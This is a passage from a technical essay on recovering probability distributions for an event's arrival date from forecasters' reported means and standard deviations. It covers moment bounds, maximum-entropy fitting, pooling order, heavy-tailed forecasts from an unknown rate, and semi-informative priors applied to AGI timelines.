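Bertsimas and Popescu also give a formula for the ceiling when a quantity can't be negative and its first three moments are known. In C's case, the third moment is useful only if the skewness is low. The two-date forecast that reaches 20% at 100 years has a skewness of 1.5. If C reports a skewness of zero, the ceiling falls to 8.75% at 100 years and 0.4% at 200. If C reports 2.7, as for a lognormal, the ceiling at 100 years is still 20%, because a tiny probability at a very distant date can add the extra skewness without noticeably changing the mean or variance. The ceiling at 200 years falls from 3.4% to 2.1%.

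Knowing the fourth moment gives a stricter limit on the probability of such remote dates. It is usually expressed as the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the squared variance. If C's kurtosis is 3, as for a Gaussian, applying Cantelli's inequality to the squared distance from the mean puts at most 0.3% of the probability beyond 200 years. The fourth moment also helps near the mean, where Cantelli's upper bound approaches 100%. *Bounding probability of small deviation* (2010) derives tight bounds for this region from the second and fourth moments.

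However, someone who reports only a mean and a standard deviation is unlikely to know the kurtosis. In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories on uncertainty in risk analysis, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) find it hard to imagine that moments beyond the second will be available in practice.

Setting a latest possible date constrains the tail less than one might expect. If C rules out anything after 150 years, the ceiling at 100 years is still 20%, because the forecast that reaches it puts nothing later than 100. The limit does create a floor just beyond the mean, as Roos and colleagues show for their measure of spread. If C is certain that the event will happen within 100 years, C must give at least a 10% chance to a wait longer than 50 years. A forecast of 30% at once, 60% at 50 years and 10% at 100 years attains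 that minimum. Beyond 62.5 years the floor is zero again. Ferson and colleagues warn analysts not to set such limits too tightly, since the most extreme value anyone has seen may be far from the most extreme possible one. For an arrival time, there is often no good reason to choose any limit.

### Where the median can be

Cantelli's ceiling is 50% when a equals one standard deviation, so the median can't be more than one standard deviation above the mean or, by symmetry, below it. C's median could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 70 years. With equal chances at 10 and 70, every value between them is a median, and a slight change in the probabilities moves the median to one end or the other. For a single-peaked forecast, a formula in *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) lowers the limit to 0.775 standard deviations, so C's median would be between about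 17 and 63 years.

The pooled mean and variance allow a pooled median anywhere from 0 to 38 years. Using each of the three forecasters' means and variances narrows this range to between 2.9 and 20.6 years. For the median to be as late as 20.6 years, the forecasters' chances of waiting at least that long must average 50%. The highest chances their means and variances allow are 4%, 46% and 100%, which just reach that average. Someone who treats the mean of 19 years as the median could therefore be too late by 16 years, but too early by less than two.

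### Are the extreme forecasts credible?

Roos and colleagues report the common criticism that only "pathological" distributions attain these inequalities. Van Parys, Goulart and Kuhn (2016), in *Generalized Gauss inequalities via semidefinite programming*, call bounds based on the first two moments overly conservative. Nobody believes that an event will happen in exactly 25 years or exactly 100 and at no time in between. Three lognormals fitted to the table give the pool about a 1.5% chance of a wait beyond 100 years, well under the 7.0% ceiling.

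But a plausible forecast can come fairly close to the ceiling. Suppose C gives an 86% chance that a current approach works and the event happens in about 29 years, and a 14% chance that the approach fails, people have to start again, and the event takes about 110 years. Around each date, the forecast is Gaussian with a standard deviation of ten years. The overall mean is 40 years, the overall standard deviation is 30, and the chance of a wait beyond 100 years is about 12%. That is more than half of the two-date maximum and well above the single-peak ceiling of 8.9%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who put weights on three different methods of prediction, could easily produce a curve with more than one peak. So it is unsafe to assume a single peak unless the forecaster has only one account of how the event will happen.

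The criticism is fair if someone uses the 7.0% ceiling as an estimate of the pool's tail probability. But the ceiling does rule out higher figures, so anyone who infers a 10% chance of a century's wait from A, B and C's six numbers has made a mistake, whatever shapes the forecasters had in mind. Inferring 1% requires an added assumption about shape, which the analyst should state. The six numbers also rule out some shapes. Ferson and colleagues note that if the chance of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, never rises over time, the standard deviation must be at least as large as the mean. All three forecasters have standard deviations below their means, so each of them must expect that chance to rise for at least part of the wait.

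The ceilings also depend on the accuracy of the standard deviations. C's ceiling at 100 years would be 31% if C's standard deviation were 40 years instead of 30, and 10% if it were 20. C may not know the standard deviation that precisely.

Ferson and colleagues add that analysts who know a mean and a variance nearly always know something else about the distribution. They recommend using that information to tighten the bounds, then carrying the whole remaining range of distributions through later calculations. They contrast this with the maximum-entropy rule, which selects a single distribution from that range.

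## Which distribution does maximum entropy select, and when does it fail?

The maximum-entropy distribution is the one that spreads probability most widely among all the distributions that fit the known facts. If the only known facts are a mean and a variance, it is a Gaussian, and this is the usual formal argument for fitting a Gaussian to them. For the pool of A, B and C, that Gaussian puts 21% of the probability before today. If we rule out past dates, a maximum-entropy distribution still exists for each forecaster, but not for the pool.

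### The counting argument

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For a list of possible dates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A date known with certainty has an entropy of 0. Ten equally likely dates have an entropy of ln 10 (about 2.3), which is the maximum for ten dates. For a density p(t), the entropy sum becomes an integral, H = −∫ p(t) ln p(t) dt. A uniform distribution over L years has an entropy of ln L, so e^H is an effective width in years.

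The physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced the rule in 1957 and later gave a counting argument for it. Suppose each run of a process produces a wait of 1, 2 or 3 years, and we know only that the average wait is 2 years. In 30 runs, ten waits of each length would fit that average, and so would 5 waits of 1 year, 20 of 2 years and 5 of 3 years. But the even split can occur in about 5.6 trillion different orders and the uneven one in only 7.6 billion, a ratio of roughly 730 to 1. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, shows that for M runs the ratio grows like e^(M(H − H′)), where H and H′ are the entropies of the two sets of proportions. For 300 runs in the same proportions, it is about 10³⁰ to 1. With many runs, nearly all the sequences that fit the average therefore have proportions close to the ones with the largest entropy.

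According to Jaynes, the prediction holds only if the known constraints include everything that constrains the process. If one person knows two averages and another knows a third as well, they will get different maximum-entropy distributions, and the first person's will be wrong about the third average. Jaynes thinks the rule is most useful when it fails, because the failure shows that a constraint is missing. By 1900, physicists using what amounts to the same rule were predicting the wrong heat capacities. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which was one of the first clues to quantum theory.

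But the counting argument has little bearing on C's forecast. The event happens once, so there is no long series of runs to count. More importantly, we want to recover the curve C had in mind, and C didn't pick it at random from all the curves with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 30. C presumably reasoned about obstacles, budgets and earlier technologies, which may have led C to strongly favour some shapes.

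Jaynes also argues from consistency, which doesn't require repeated trials. Two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, so there should be an impersonal rule for turning information into probabilities. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, summarises the case for Jaynes's rule by saying that it chooses the distribution least committal about whatever the evidence leaves open. This gives two analysts with the same table a reason to fit the same curve, but no reason to think the curve is C's.

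### From two constraints to a Gaussian

To find the density with the largest entropy, we can use Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising something under constraints. There are three constraints here: the density must integrate to 1, its mean must be M, and the average of T² must be M² + V, where V is the variance. Each constraint gets a multiplier, and we look for the density at which a small change in p(t) at any date leaves this total unchanged:

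−∫ p ln p dt + λ₀(∫ p dt − 1) + λ₁(∫ t p dt − M) + λ₂(∫ t² p dt − M² − V)

Differentiating with respect to p(t) gives −ln p(t) − 1 + λ₀ + λ₁t + λ₂t² = 0, so

p(t) = exp(λ₀ − 1 + λ₁t + λ₂t²)

The density is the exponential of a quadratic. If t can be any real number, λ₂ must be negative, because otherwise the density would not shrink in both directions and could not integrate to 1. Completing the square then gives a Gaussian with mean M and variance V.

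The derivative only shows that the Gaussian is a candidate. Kume, Villa and Walker (*Optimal Prior Pooling from Expert Opinions*, 2022) get the general result from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a density q approximates a density p. It is the average of ln(p/q), weighted by p, and is never negative. Let q be the Gaussian and p any other density with the same mean and variance. Because ln q is quadratic in t, its average depends only on the mean and variance, so it is the same under p as under q. The divergence therefore reduces to H(q) − H(p), which can't be negative, so no such p has a larger entropy than the Gaussian.

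Almost the same algebra gives a second argument for the Gaussian, which doesn't depend on Jaynes at all. Suppose the pool has some unknown density p, and we want the Gaussian closest to it. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

−H(p) + ln(s√(2π)) + (V + (M − m)²)/(2s²)

The first term doesn't involve m or s, and the rest is smallest when m = M and s² = V, whatever the shape of p. So the Gaussian with the pool's mean and variance is the closest Gaussian to the pool, even if the pool has three peaks and a long tail.

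But the closest Gaussian can still be a poor fit. For A, B and C it has a mean of 19 years and a standard deviation of 23.5, so today lies 0.81 standard deviations below the mean, and 21% of the probability falls in the past. It also gives a 0.03% chance of a wait beyond 100 years, while three fitted lognormals give about 1.5%. Widening the Gaussian to match that tail puts even more probability in the past. With the same mean, it needs a standard deviation of 37 years to give a 1.5% chance beyond 100 years, and 31% of its probability then falls before today.

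The direction of the divergence also matters. The formula averages over the pool's dates; averaging over the Gaussian's dates instead would make the divergence infinite for every Gaussian, because each one gives some probability to past dates that have zero probability in the pool.

### Years or log years

The distribution that maximum entropy selects also depends on the scale used for time. Suppose we know only that an event will happen between 1 and 100 years from now. Maximizing entropy over the number of years gives a uniform distribution, with a 9% chance that the event happens within ten years. Maximizing it over the logarithm of the number of years makes the logarithm uniform instead, and the chance rises to 50%.

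Jaynes recognised this problem and didn't think maximum entropy alone could solve it for continuous quantities. Changing from T to ln T subtracts the average of ln T from the entropy, so the density with the highest entropy on one scale may not have the highest on the other. He proposed looking for changes, such as a change of units, that turn the problem into an equivalent one, and requiring the same answer before and after. This works when the problem has such a symmetry, but a forecast tied to particular numbers of years may not have one.

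If forecasters reported the mean and variance of ln T, maximum entropy would select a Gaussian for ln T, and therefore a lognormal for T, whether we computed the entropy of T or of ln T. The two entropies differ by the mean of ln T, which would be fixed by the forecast and so would be the same for every candidate distribution.

No maximum-entropy distribution exists if we fix the mean and variance of T but maximise the entropy of ln T. For example, with C's mean of 40 years and standard deviation of 30, we could put 1% of the probability within the next day and spread it evenly over ln T, down to ever smaller fractions of a second. The mean and variance would hardly change, but the entropy of ln T would grow without limit.

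Fitting a lognormal to C's mean and standard deviation in years is reasonable, but the maximum-entropy rule doesn't justify it, because the fit assumes a shape and uses the two numbers only to set its parameters. Uffink (1996) raises a more general issue with the usual practice of treating averages from data as exact constraints on the distribution. He finds Jaynes's argument for this practice unsatisfactory and notes that other ways of turning the same data into constraints lead to very different distributions. In C's case, the maximum-entropy fit has a thin tail if the table gives the mean and standard deviation in years, and a heavy tail if it gives them in log years.

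### Ruling out the past

Jaynes begins *Prior Probabilities* by warning against ignoring known limits. If we know that a quantity is below 6, a standard analysis that leaves this out might estimate it at 8, with an interval from 7 to 9. The pooled Gaussian similarly puts a fifth of its probability on values we know are impossible.

If we cut the Gaussian off at today and rescale the rest, the mean becomes 27.6 years and the standard deviation 17.8, instead of 19 and 23.5. We therefore have to maximise the entropy among distributions on future dates only. The derivation still gives the exponential of a quadratic, but t now runs from zero upwards, so the density can take two forms. If λ₂ is negative, it is a truncated Gaussian, meaning a bell curve with everything before today removed. The full curve's peak may lie before or after today. If λ₂ is zero, the density is an exponential.

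Neither a truncated Gaussian nor an exponential can have a standard deviation above its mean. A Gaussian truncated at today has a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.76 if its peak is at today. The coefficient rises to 0.91 if the peak is two of the untruncated Gaussian's standard deviations before today, and to 0.97 if it is five. As the peak moves further back, the part of the curve after today approaches an exponential, and the coefficient approaches 1 without reaching it.

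Dowson and Wragg (1973), in *Maximum-entropy distributions having prescribed first and second moments*, showed that when only future dates are allowed, a maximum-entropy distribution exists if and only if the coefficient of variation is at most 1. Equivalently, the average of T², which is the variance plus the squared mean, is at most twice the squared mean. The distribution is a truncated Gaussian when the coefficient is below 1 and an exponential when it is exactly 1.

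A, B and C are all below 1, so each has a solution:

| Forecaster | Coefficient of variation | Peak of the bell curve (years) | Its standard deviation before truncation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| B | 0.67 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| C | 0.75 | 2.3 | 49.1 |

C expects the longest wait, but C's fitted curve has the earliest peak, at 2.3 years. The curve is almost exactly the right-hand half of a very wide bell curve. If C's standard deviation were 31 years instead of 30, the density would fall from the first day onwards. C might have had such a curve in mind, but someone with a mean of 40 years could easily think that the event is nearly impossible in the next five. The mean and variance don't include this belief, so the maximum entropy rule doesn't take it into account.

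The maximum-entropy distribution can imply quite definite opinions about the far future, so although people often describe it as the least informative distribution, it isn't necessarily the most cautious. C's curve puts the chance of a wait beyond 200 years at about 1 in 18,000, although C's mean and standard deviation allow anything up to 3.4%. The curve also implies that the yearly chance of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, keeps rising, from 1.6% now to 4.8% after a century and 8.7% after two. C may not hold either of these opinions.

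Jaynes himself writes that the rule gives reliable predictions only of quantities for which it produces a sharply peaked distribution. In the physics of gases, enormous numbers of particles produce such peaks. C's arrival time has no such peak. Its effective width on the fitted curve is about 103 years, which is about as wide as its mean allows. The fit fills in missing detail by convention, and that detail includes the tail.

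### Where the pool's extra variance goes

The pool has a coefficient of variation of 23.5/19 = 1.24. Its average T² is 914, which exceeds the limit of 722 for a mean of 19, so no distribution that fits the pool has maximum entropy. The entropies of the distributions that fit still have a least upper bound. Novi Inverardi and Tagliani (2021), in *Stieltjes and Hamburger Reduced Moment Problem When MaxEnt Solution Does Not Exist*, prove that this bound is the entropy of the exponential distribution with the same mean. Here it is 1 + ln 19, or about 3.944.

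That exponential has a standard deviation of 19 years, so it is too narrow. But we can get close to its entropy with the right mean and variance by adding a small lump of probability at a very late date. A probability ε at a date L adds εL² to the average of T², so the later the lump, the less probability it needs to supply the missing 192 or so. The table gives the lump a width of 100 years and slightly lowers the mean of the exponential part to compensate:

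| Centre of the lump | Probability in the lump | Entropy below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 4,800 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 52 million | 0.0001 |

Every row has a mean of exactly 19 years and a variance of exactly 553. Moving the lump later always increases the entropy, so no position maximizes it. In the limit the lump contains no probability, and only the exponential remains, with a variance of 361 instead of 553.

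The rule treats the missing variance rather perversely here. Most of the pool's variance comes from C, but the maximisation accounts for the excess with a tiny chance of a wait of thousands of years, and the distribution over the next two centuries looks as it would if the variance were 361. The limiting exponential gives a 0.5% chance of a wait beyond 100 years, whether the pool's variance is 553 or 5,530.

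Novi Inverardi and Tagliani suggest keeping the variance and adding a made-up third moment (the average of T³). A maximum then exists, and raising the third moment brings the entropy as close to the ceiling as desired. In their example, with a mean of 1 and an average square of 2.1, just over the limit of 2, a third moment of 20 brings the entropy within 0.0001 of the ceiling. The resulting curve is hard to distinguish from the exponential on an ordinary plot, but a logarithmic plot shows a small bump far to the right, which they call a "wiggle". As the third moment rises, the bump moves outwards and shrinks, until a standard numerical integration with fixed points can miss it.

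They see two common workarounds, cutting the range off at a late date and ignoring the variance, as "forced" solutions that conflict with the maximum entropy principle. They also prove that ignoring the variance makes little practical difference to cumulative probabilities. If the entropy is within ε of the ceiling, these probabilities change by at most √(2ε). With their ε of 0.0001, the bound is 1.4 percentage points. This is less of a concern for a median than for a tail, since it is nearly as large as the pool's whole probability beyond 100 years under a lognormal fit. The result doesn't cover quantities that grow without limit, such as a cost proportional to the square of the wait, because the distant bump still affects them.

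### Adding skewness or a latest date

On the whole real line, maximum entropy selects no distribution if a nonzero skewness is specified along with the mean and variance. The Lagrange method gives the exponential of a cubic, and a cubic goes to plus infinity in one direction. The density therefore can't integrate to 1 unless the cubic term is zero, which leaves a Gaussian, whose skewness is zero. For any nonzero skewness, the entropy can approach the Gaussian's but not equal it.

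A tiny probability placed far out can supply the extra skewness, just as it could the extra variance. Three symmetric forecasts produce a skewness of 1.57. Starting from the pooled Gaussian, an analyst can match that by placing about 2 chances in 100,000 at 1,000 years, or 2 in 100 million at 10,000 years, and making small adjustments elsewhere to restore the mean and variance. The further out the probability sits, the less of it is needed, so adding the correct skewness and maximising entropy again leads back to the Gaussian, with its 0.03% beyond 100 years.

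When only future dates are allowed, whether a maximum entropy distribution exists depends on which moments we know. Under Novi Inverardi and Tagliani's existence conditions, the pool would have a solution again if we also knew its third moment, as long as it was finite. C's solution is a truncated Gaussian with a skewness of 0.98, but there would be no solution if C also reported a higher skewness. This would happen if C had a lognormal in mind and reported its skewness of 2.7.

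Setting a latest possible date makes the range finite, and Dowson and Wragg show that a maximum-entropy distribution then always exists and is unique. The coefficient of t² in the exponent can now be positive, because the density no longer has to fall towards zero at ever later dates. For the pool, this produces a density that falls over most of the range and then rises again near the cut-off.

Oddly, moving the cut-off later makes a wait of more than 100 years less likely, because less probability is needed near a later cut-off to supply the extra variance. If nothing can happen after year 200, the maximum-entropy curve gives the pool a 1.6% chance of such a wait. With a cut-off at year 1,000, the chance is 0.7%, and about 0.02% of the probability piles up near the end of the range. As the cut-off moves further out, the chance approaches the exponential's 0.5%. An analyst who picks 1,000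 years as a harmless technical limit therefore gets less than half the probability that a 200-year limit would give.

### Fitting before or after pooling

The two methods so far are to pool the three forecasters' means and variances and fit one distribution to the result, or to fit a distribution to each forecaster and average the three curves. Both give a pooled mean of 19 years, and every distribution below except the exponential also has a variance of 553.

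| Method | Before today | Beyond 100 years | Beyond 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, then fit one Gaussian | 21% | 0.03% | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Pool, then take the limiting exponential | 0 | 0.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fit three Gaussians, then pool | 7% | 0.76% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fit three truncated Gaussians, then pool | 0 | 1.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fit three lognormals, then pool | 0 | 1.5% | 0.1% (10⁻³) |

Changing the order raises the Gaussian figure at 100 years by a factor of about 26. The single Gaussian has to cover both A's early dates and C's late ones, and its standard deviation of 23.5 years is too small for C. In the mixture, C has its own Gaussian with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 30, so 100 years is two standard deviations above C's mean, compared with nearly three and a half above the mean of the single Gaussian.

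The maximum entropy principle favours fitting a distribution to each forecaster before pooling. Jaynes says that users must make sure all the relevant information goes into the equations, and pooling first reduces six numbers to two. Fitting first also maximises the entropy of drawing a forecaster and then a date. That entropy is the sum of the entropy of choosing the forecaster, which the equal weights fix at ln 3, and the average entropy of the three distributions, so maximising each forecaster's entropy separately maximises the total. Fitting first also avoids the existence problem here, because A, B and C each have a coefficient of variation below 1. The method would still fail for a forecaster whose standard deviation was larger than the mean, which could well happen with a heavy-tailed forecast.

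The choice of shape matters much less than the order at 100 years and much more at 200. The truncated Gaussians and the lognormals agree on 1.5% at 100 years, mainly because C's two fitted curves happen to have nearly equal tail probabilities there, 4.5% and 4.4%. By 200 years, the lognormal mixture's tail probability is more than fifty times the truncated Gaussian mixture's, a difference that checking only the 100-year figures would miss. We can't determine from the six numbers which is closer to the truth.

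For C, the truncated Gaussian has higher entropy than the lognormal, 4.64 compared with 4.48. If C's forecast described a process that ran a hundred times, then by Jaynes's count the truncated Gaussian's proportions could arise in millions of times more ways than the lognormal's. That count doesn't apply to one event and one forecaster, so a single good reason to expect a heavy tail should outweigh the 0.16 difference in entropy.

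### Entropy as a rule for combining experts

*Maximum entropy aggregation of individual opinions* (Levy and Delic, 1994) and *Maximum Entropy Aggregation of Expert Predictions* (Myung, Ramamoorti and Bailey, 1996) address a different problem. They use entropy to derive the pooling rule itself, rather than to fill in the shape of each forecast. Myung and colleagues consider predictions of an event with a discrete set of outcomes. They measure an expert's competence by the distance between the expert's predictions and what happened, and their rule accounts for competence and any dependence between experts. Someone with a record of past predictions could use it to decide how much weight A deserves relative to C, but not to recover the distribution behind C's mean and variance.

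Kume and colleagues also derive a pooling rule from an information principle. They average the square roots of the experts' densities, choosing the weights that make the pooled density as smooth as possible. The weights may be negative. The rule requires the experts' densities, so someone must fit them first.

*A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process* (Wilmers, 2015) describes a rule by Kern-Isberner and Rödder that combines the two uses of entropy. The rule fits a maximum-entropy distribution to each source, then averages the distributions with weights proportional to e^H, where H is each distribution's entropy. If we extend this to continuous dates, the truncated Gaussians for A, B and C have effective widths of 11, 29 and 103 years, so C gets 72% of the weight and A gets 8%. The chance of a wait beyond 100 years rises from 1.5% to 3.2%. The logarithmic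 pool of Gaussians instead gave A 87% of the weight. Equal weights at least don't favor A or C because of the width of their curves.

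## Why do forecasts of dates have heavy tails?

We can't tell from C's mean and standard deviation whether C's tail is thin, like a truncated Gaussian's, or heavy, like a lognormal's. Looking at how people forecast dates can help us judge, because several ordinary ways of reasoning about an uncertain wait produce a heavy tail without any extreme assumption.

### An unknown yearly chance

An exponential forecast doesn't have a heavy tail, but it assumes that the event's yearly chance is constant and known, and forecasters rarely know it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has a constant rate of λ per year but is unsure what λ is. The forecaster could describe that uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for a positive quantity, which has density β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ)/Γ(α). Here α sets the shape, β sets the scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%.

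For a known λ, the chance of a wait longer than t is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the possible values of λ gives

P(T > t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ)/Γ(α) dλ = β^α/(β + t)^α = (1 + t/β)^(−α)

The integral is easy because multiplying by e^(−λt) only changes β to β + t in the exponent. The result is the Lomax distribution, a power law shifted to start at zero.

If α = 1.5 and β = 10, the average rate is 0.15 per year. The median wait is 5.9 years, the mean is 20, and the chance of waiting more than 100 years is 2.7%. A forecaster certain that the rate was 0.15 would have a median not much earlier, at 4.6 years, but would give a wait of more than 100 years only about a 1 in 3 million chance. Nearly all the difference comes from low rates. The gamma distribution puts about 6% of its probability on rates below 0.02, and those rates account for almost four fifths of the chance of waiting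 more than 100 years.

The chance that the event happens in the next year also falls as time passes without it, because a long wait is evidence that the rate was low all along. In this example, that chance is 13% at the start, 7% after ten years and 1.3% after a hundred.

This forecast, a Lomax distribution with α = 1.5, has a finite mean but an infinite variance. The mean of an arrival time T equals the area under its tail-probability curve, P(T > t), and the mean of T² equals the area under 2t times that curve. For late dates the Lomax tail shrinks like t^(−α), so the mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the mean of T², and so the variance, only if α is above 2.

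The tail depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to rates near zero, and the gamma distribution is just a convenient way to describe uncertainty about the rate. If a forecaster is sure that the rate is at least 0.01 per year, the tail of their forecast shrinks at least as fast as an exponential with that rate. The tail follows a power law when the forecaster can't rule out any rate above zero, however small, and a smaller α puts more probability on the tiny rates.

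If a forecaster believes that an event has a constant but unknown yearly chance, no maximum-entropy distribution fits their mean and variance. Uncertainty about the rate always makes the average of T² more than twice the squared mean, which is the limit that Dowson and Wragg found for maximum-entropy distributions.

### Events with few precedents

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the unknown chance of an event. If the event has happened in S out of N trials, the rule gives it a chance of (S + 1)/(N + 2) on the next trial. The rule adds one imagined success and one imagined failure, called virtual observations, to the actual count.

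Laplace's rule gives different probabilities for a first-time event depending on the length of a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the probability approaches 50%.

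Sevilla and Erdil therefore model events in continuous time, with a constant but unknown rate. They start from a prior that gives the same answers whether time is measured in days or years. After S events in T years, the forecaster's distribution for the rate is a gamma with α = S and β = T. The chance of no event in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−S), which is a Lomax tail. If nothing has happened yet, S is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1 for every t, so they add one virtual success and get (1 + t/T)^(−1).

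The exponent α is then the number of events that the forecaster has learned from. Their example is earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, seen from 2022. Extending their formulas to a century gives:

| What the forecaster knows | α | β (years) | Chance of no such earthquake for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last one was 7 years ago | 1 | 7 | 6.5% |
| The dates of the last 3 | 2 | 12 | 1.1% |
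| The dates of the last 14 | 13 | 116.5 | 0.03% |

Thirteen gaps between earthquakes are enough to estimate the rate fairly well, so the forecast is close to exponential. With one event or none, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. Forecasts therefore have the heaviest tails for unprecedented events, where people most often have to rely on experts.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual success makes very low rates artificially unlikely. If there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short, the rule gives too high a chance of early arrival.

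### Semi-informative priors for AI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied a version of Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems are, and considered what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort has gone into the field since 1956 and that it hasn't yet produced AGI.

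Laplace's rule with yearly trials does badly here. It would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson keeps the virtual observations but chooses them to match the record of other ambitious research efforts. If the chance on the first trial is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

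The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the forecaster's estimated chance of success falls as failures accumulate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the chance starts at 1/100. After 100 failures, it is 1/200 with one virtual success and 1/110 with ten.

Davidson's central choice for yearly trials is a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success. After 64 years without success up to 2020, this gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The median wait from 2020 is 363 years, and there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 3,200. The distribution is a discrete version of a Lomax with α = 1, so its mean is infinite. In general, the number of virtual successes, v, corresponds to α. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, all of which give an infinite mean.

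The report also defines trials in other ways, such as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. As long as the field grows by a steady percentage each year, these trials happen at a steady rate. If the number of researchers levelled off, each further 1% would take longer than the last, and the tail in calendar years would be even heavier.

Davidson averaged the different kinds of trial, put 10% on AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Both are far below what Kokotajlo and most other forecasters now expect, as expected from a method that leaves out all the progress AI has made. Davidson lists this omission as a weakness and meant the result as a starting point for updating. The argument about the tail doesn't depend on those dates. If the yearly chance were fixed at 1/300, the forecaster would still give the next year a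 chance of 1/300 after 10,000 years of failure, which Davidson finds unreasonable. Davidson's method instead lowers the chance as failures accumulate, and this makes the tail a power law.

### Multiplied uncertainties

Forecasters often estimate a date by multiplying factors. They might divide the amount of work left by the number of people doing it and by how fast each person works, then multiply by an allowance for rework. The logarithm of the result is the sum of the logarithms of the factors. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities of similar size is roughly Gaussian, so the arrival time is roughly lognormal.

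C's numbers could easily arise in this way. The lognormal with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 30 has a median of 32. Multiplying four independent factors, each with a typical error of about 40% up or down, would produce it. If all four turn out 1.4 times worse than expected, the wait is 123 years, which is 91 years above the median. If all four turn out 1.4 times better, the wait is 8 years, which is only 24 years below the median, even though the errors are the same size as ratios.

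The factors also have to be independent, and they may not be. If the same misjudgement affects all four, for instance because the problem is harder than C thinks, their errors add up instead of partly cancelling. The median stays at 32 years, but the chance of waiting more than 100 years rises from 4.4% to 20%.

A lognormal has finite moments, so this mechanism gives lighter tails than an unknown yearly chance does. But the central limit theorem is least reliable in the tails, and a single factor can make them heavier than a lognormal's. Dividing by an uncertain speed is particularly risky, because the wait has a power-law tail if the speed might be close to zero, just as it did when the rate might be. In an online forum thread, *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. "log-normal") to use for AGI timelines?*, one participant calls the lognormal a good first guess but says its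 tails are too small at both ends, and suggests the log-logistic, a similar curve with power-law tails.

### The slowest member of the pool

A linear pool can have a heavy tail even if most of its forecasts have thin ones, because the heaviest tail dominates at late enough dates. Suppose A and B are lognormal and the third forecaster is the Lomax one, with a mean of 20 years. The pool's chance of a wait beyond 100 years is 0.91%. Nearly all of this comes from the Lomax forecaster, who gives such a wait a 2.7% chance and has a third of the weight. B adds about 0.002%.

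Reducing the Lomax forecaster's weight from a third to 1% lowers the pool's tail by a factor of about 33 but doesn't change how fast the tail shrinks. The pool's variance is infinite at either weight. Davidson notes the same effect when averaging several priors. In the long run, the average has the tail of the prior with the fewest virtual successes, whatever that prior's weight.

A pool can also look heavy-tailed over a long range when it isn't. If A, B and C all had exponential forecasts with means of 5, 12 and 40 years, the pool's yearly rate would start at 10%, fall to about 4% after 20 years and then level off at C's 2.5%. The rate falls because each year without the event shifts weight from A's forecast, and then B's, to C's. The same shift occurs in one of Davidson's examples, where three priors with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weights in 1956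 and have weights of 7%, 36% and 56% by 2020. A falling yearly chance over a few decades, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, may therefore come from averaging a few scenarios, in which case we can't infer the far tail from it.

Logarithmic pooling has the opposite effect. It multiplies the densities, so a single Gaussian member gives the whole pool a thin tail.

### The chance that it never happens

The event may never happen, because it is impossible, a catastrophe comes first, or governments ban it for good. Even a one-in-a-million chance of this makes the mean wait infinite. The mean wait is the area under the curve of the probability that the event has not yet happened, plotted over time, and that area is infinite because the probability never drops below one in a million.

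Quantiles are much less sensitive. If the Lomax forecaster sets aside 10% for never, the median moves from 5.9 years to 7.2. The chance of waiting more than 100 years rises from 2.7% to 12.5%, and four fifths of that is now the chance that the event never happens. (With more than 50% on never, there is no median either.)

The probability that the event never happens grows as the wait continues, because it is the only possibility that delay doesn't count against. For this forecaster, it would be 37% after 20 years without the event and 80% after 100. It grows fastest for people who expected early success. Davidson tried an initial weight of 20% on AGI being impossible, starting from 1956. By 2020, that weight had risen to only 23% when the first-trial probability was 1/300, but to 67% when it was 1/10.

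The mean conditional on arrival, which averages only the cases in which the event happens, can fall when a forecast becomes more pessimistic. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance of arrival after 20 years on average and a 10% chance of arrival after about 500 years, for a mean of 68 years. If she then learns of an obstacle and decides that the event will never happen in the slow 10% of cases, the conditional mean falls from 68 years to 20.

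### Reported standard deviations when the true one is infinite

A computer will always print a standard deviation. If the forecaster ran a simulation of the Lomax forecast with α = 1.5, the number would depend on choices that have nothing to do with the event. One is the latest date the program allows. This table shows the exact mean and standard deviation if the program records every later date as the cut-off:

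| Cut-off (years) | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 18.0 | 54 |
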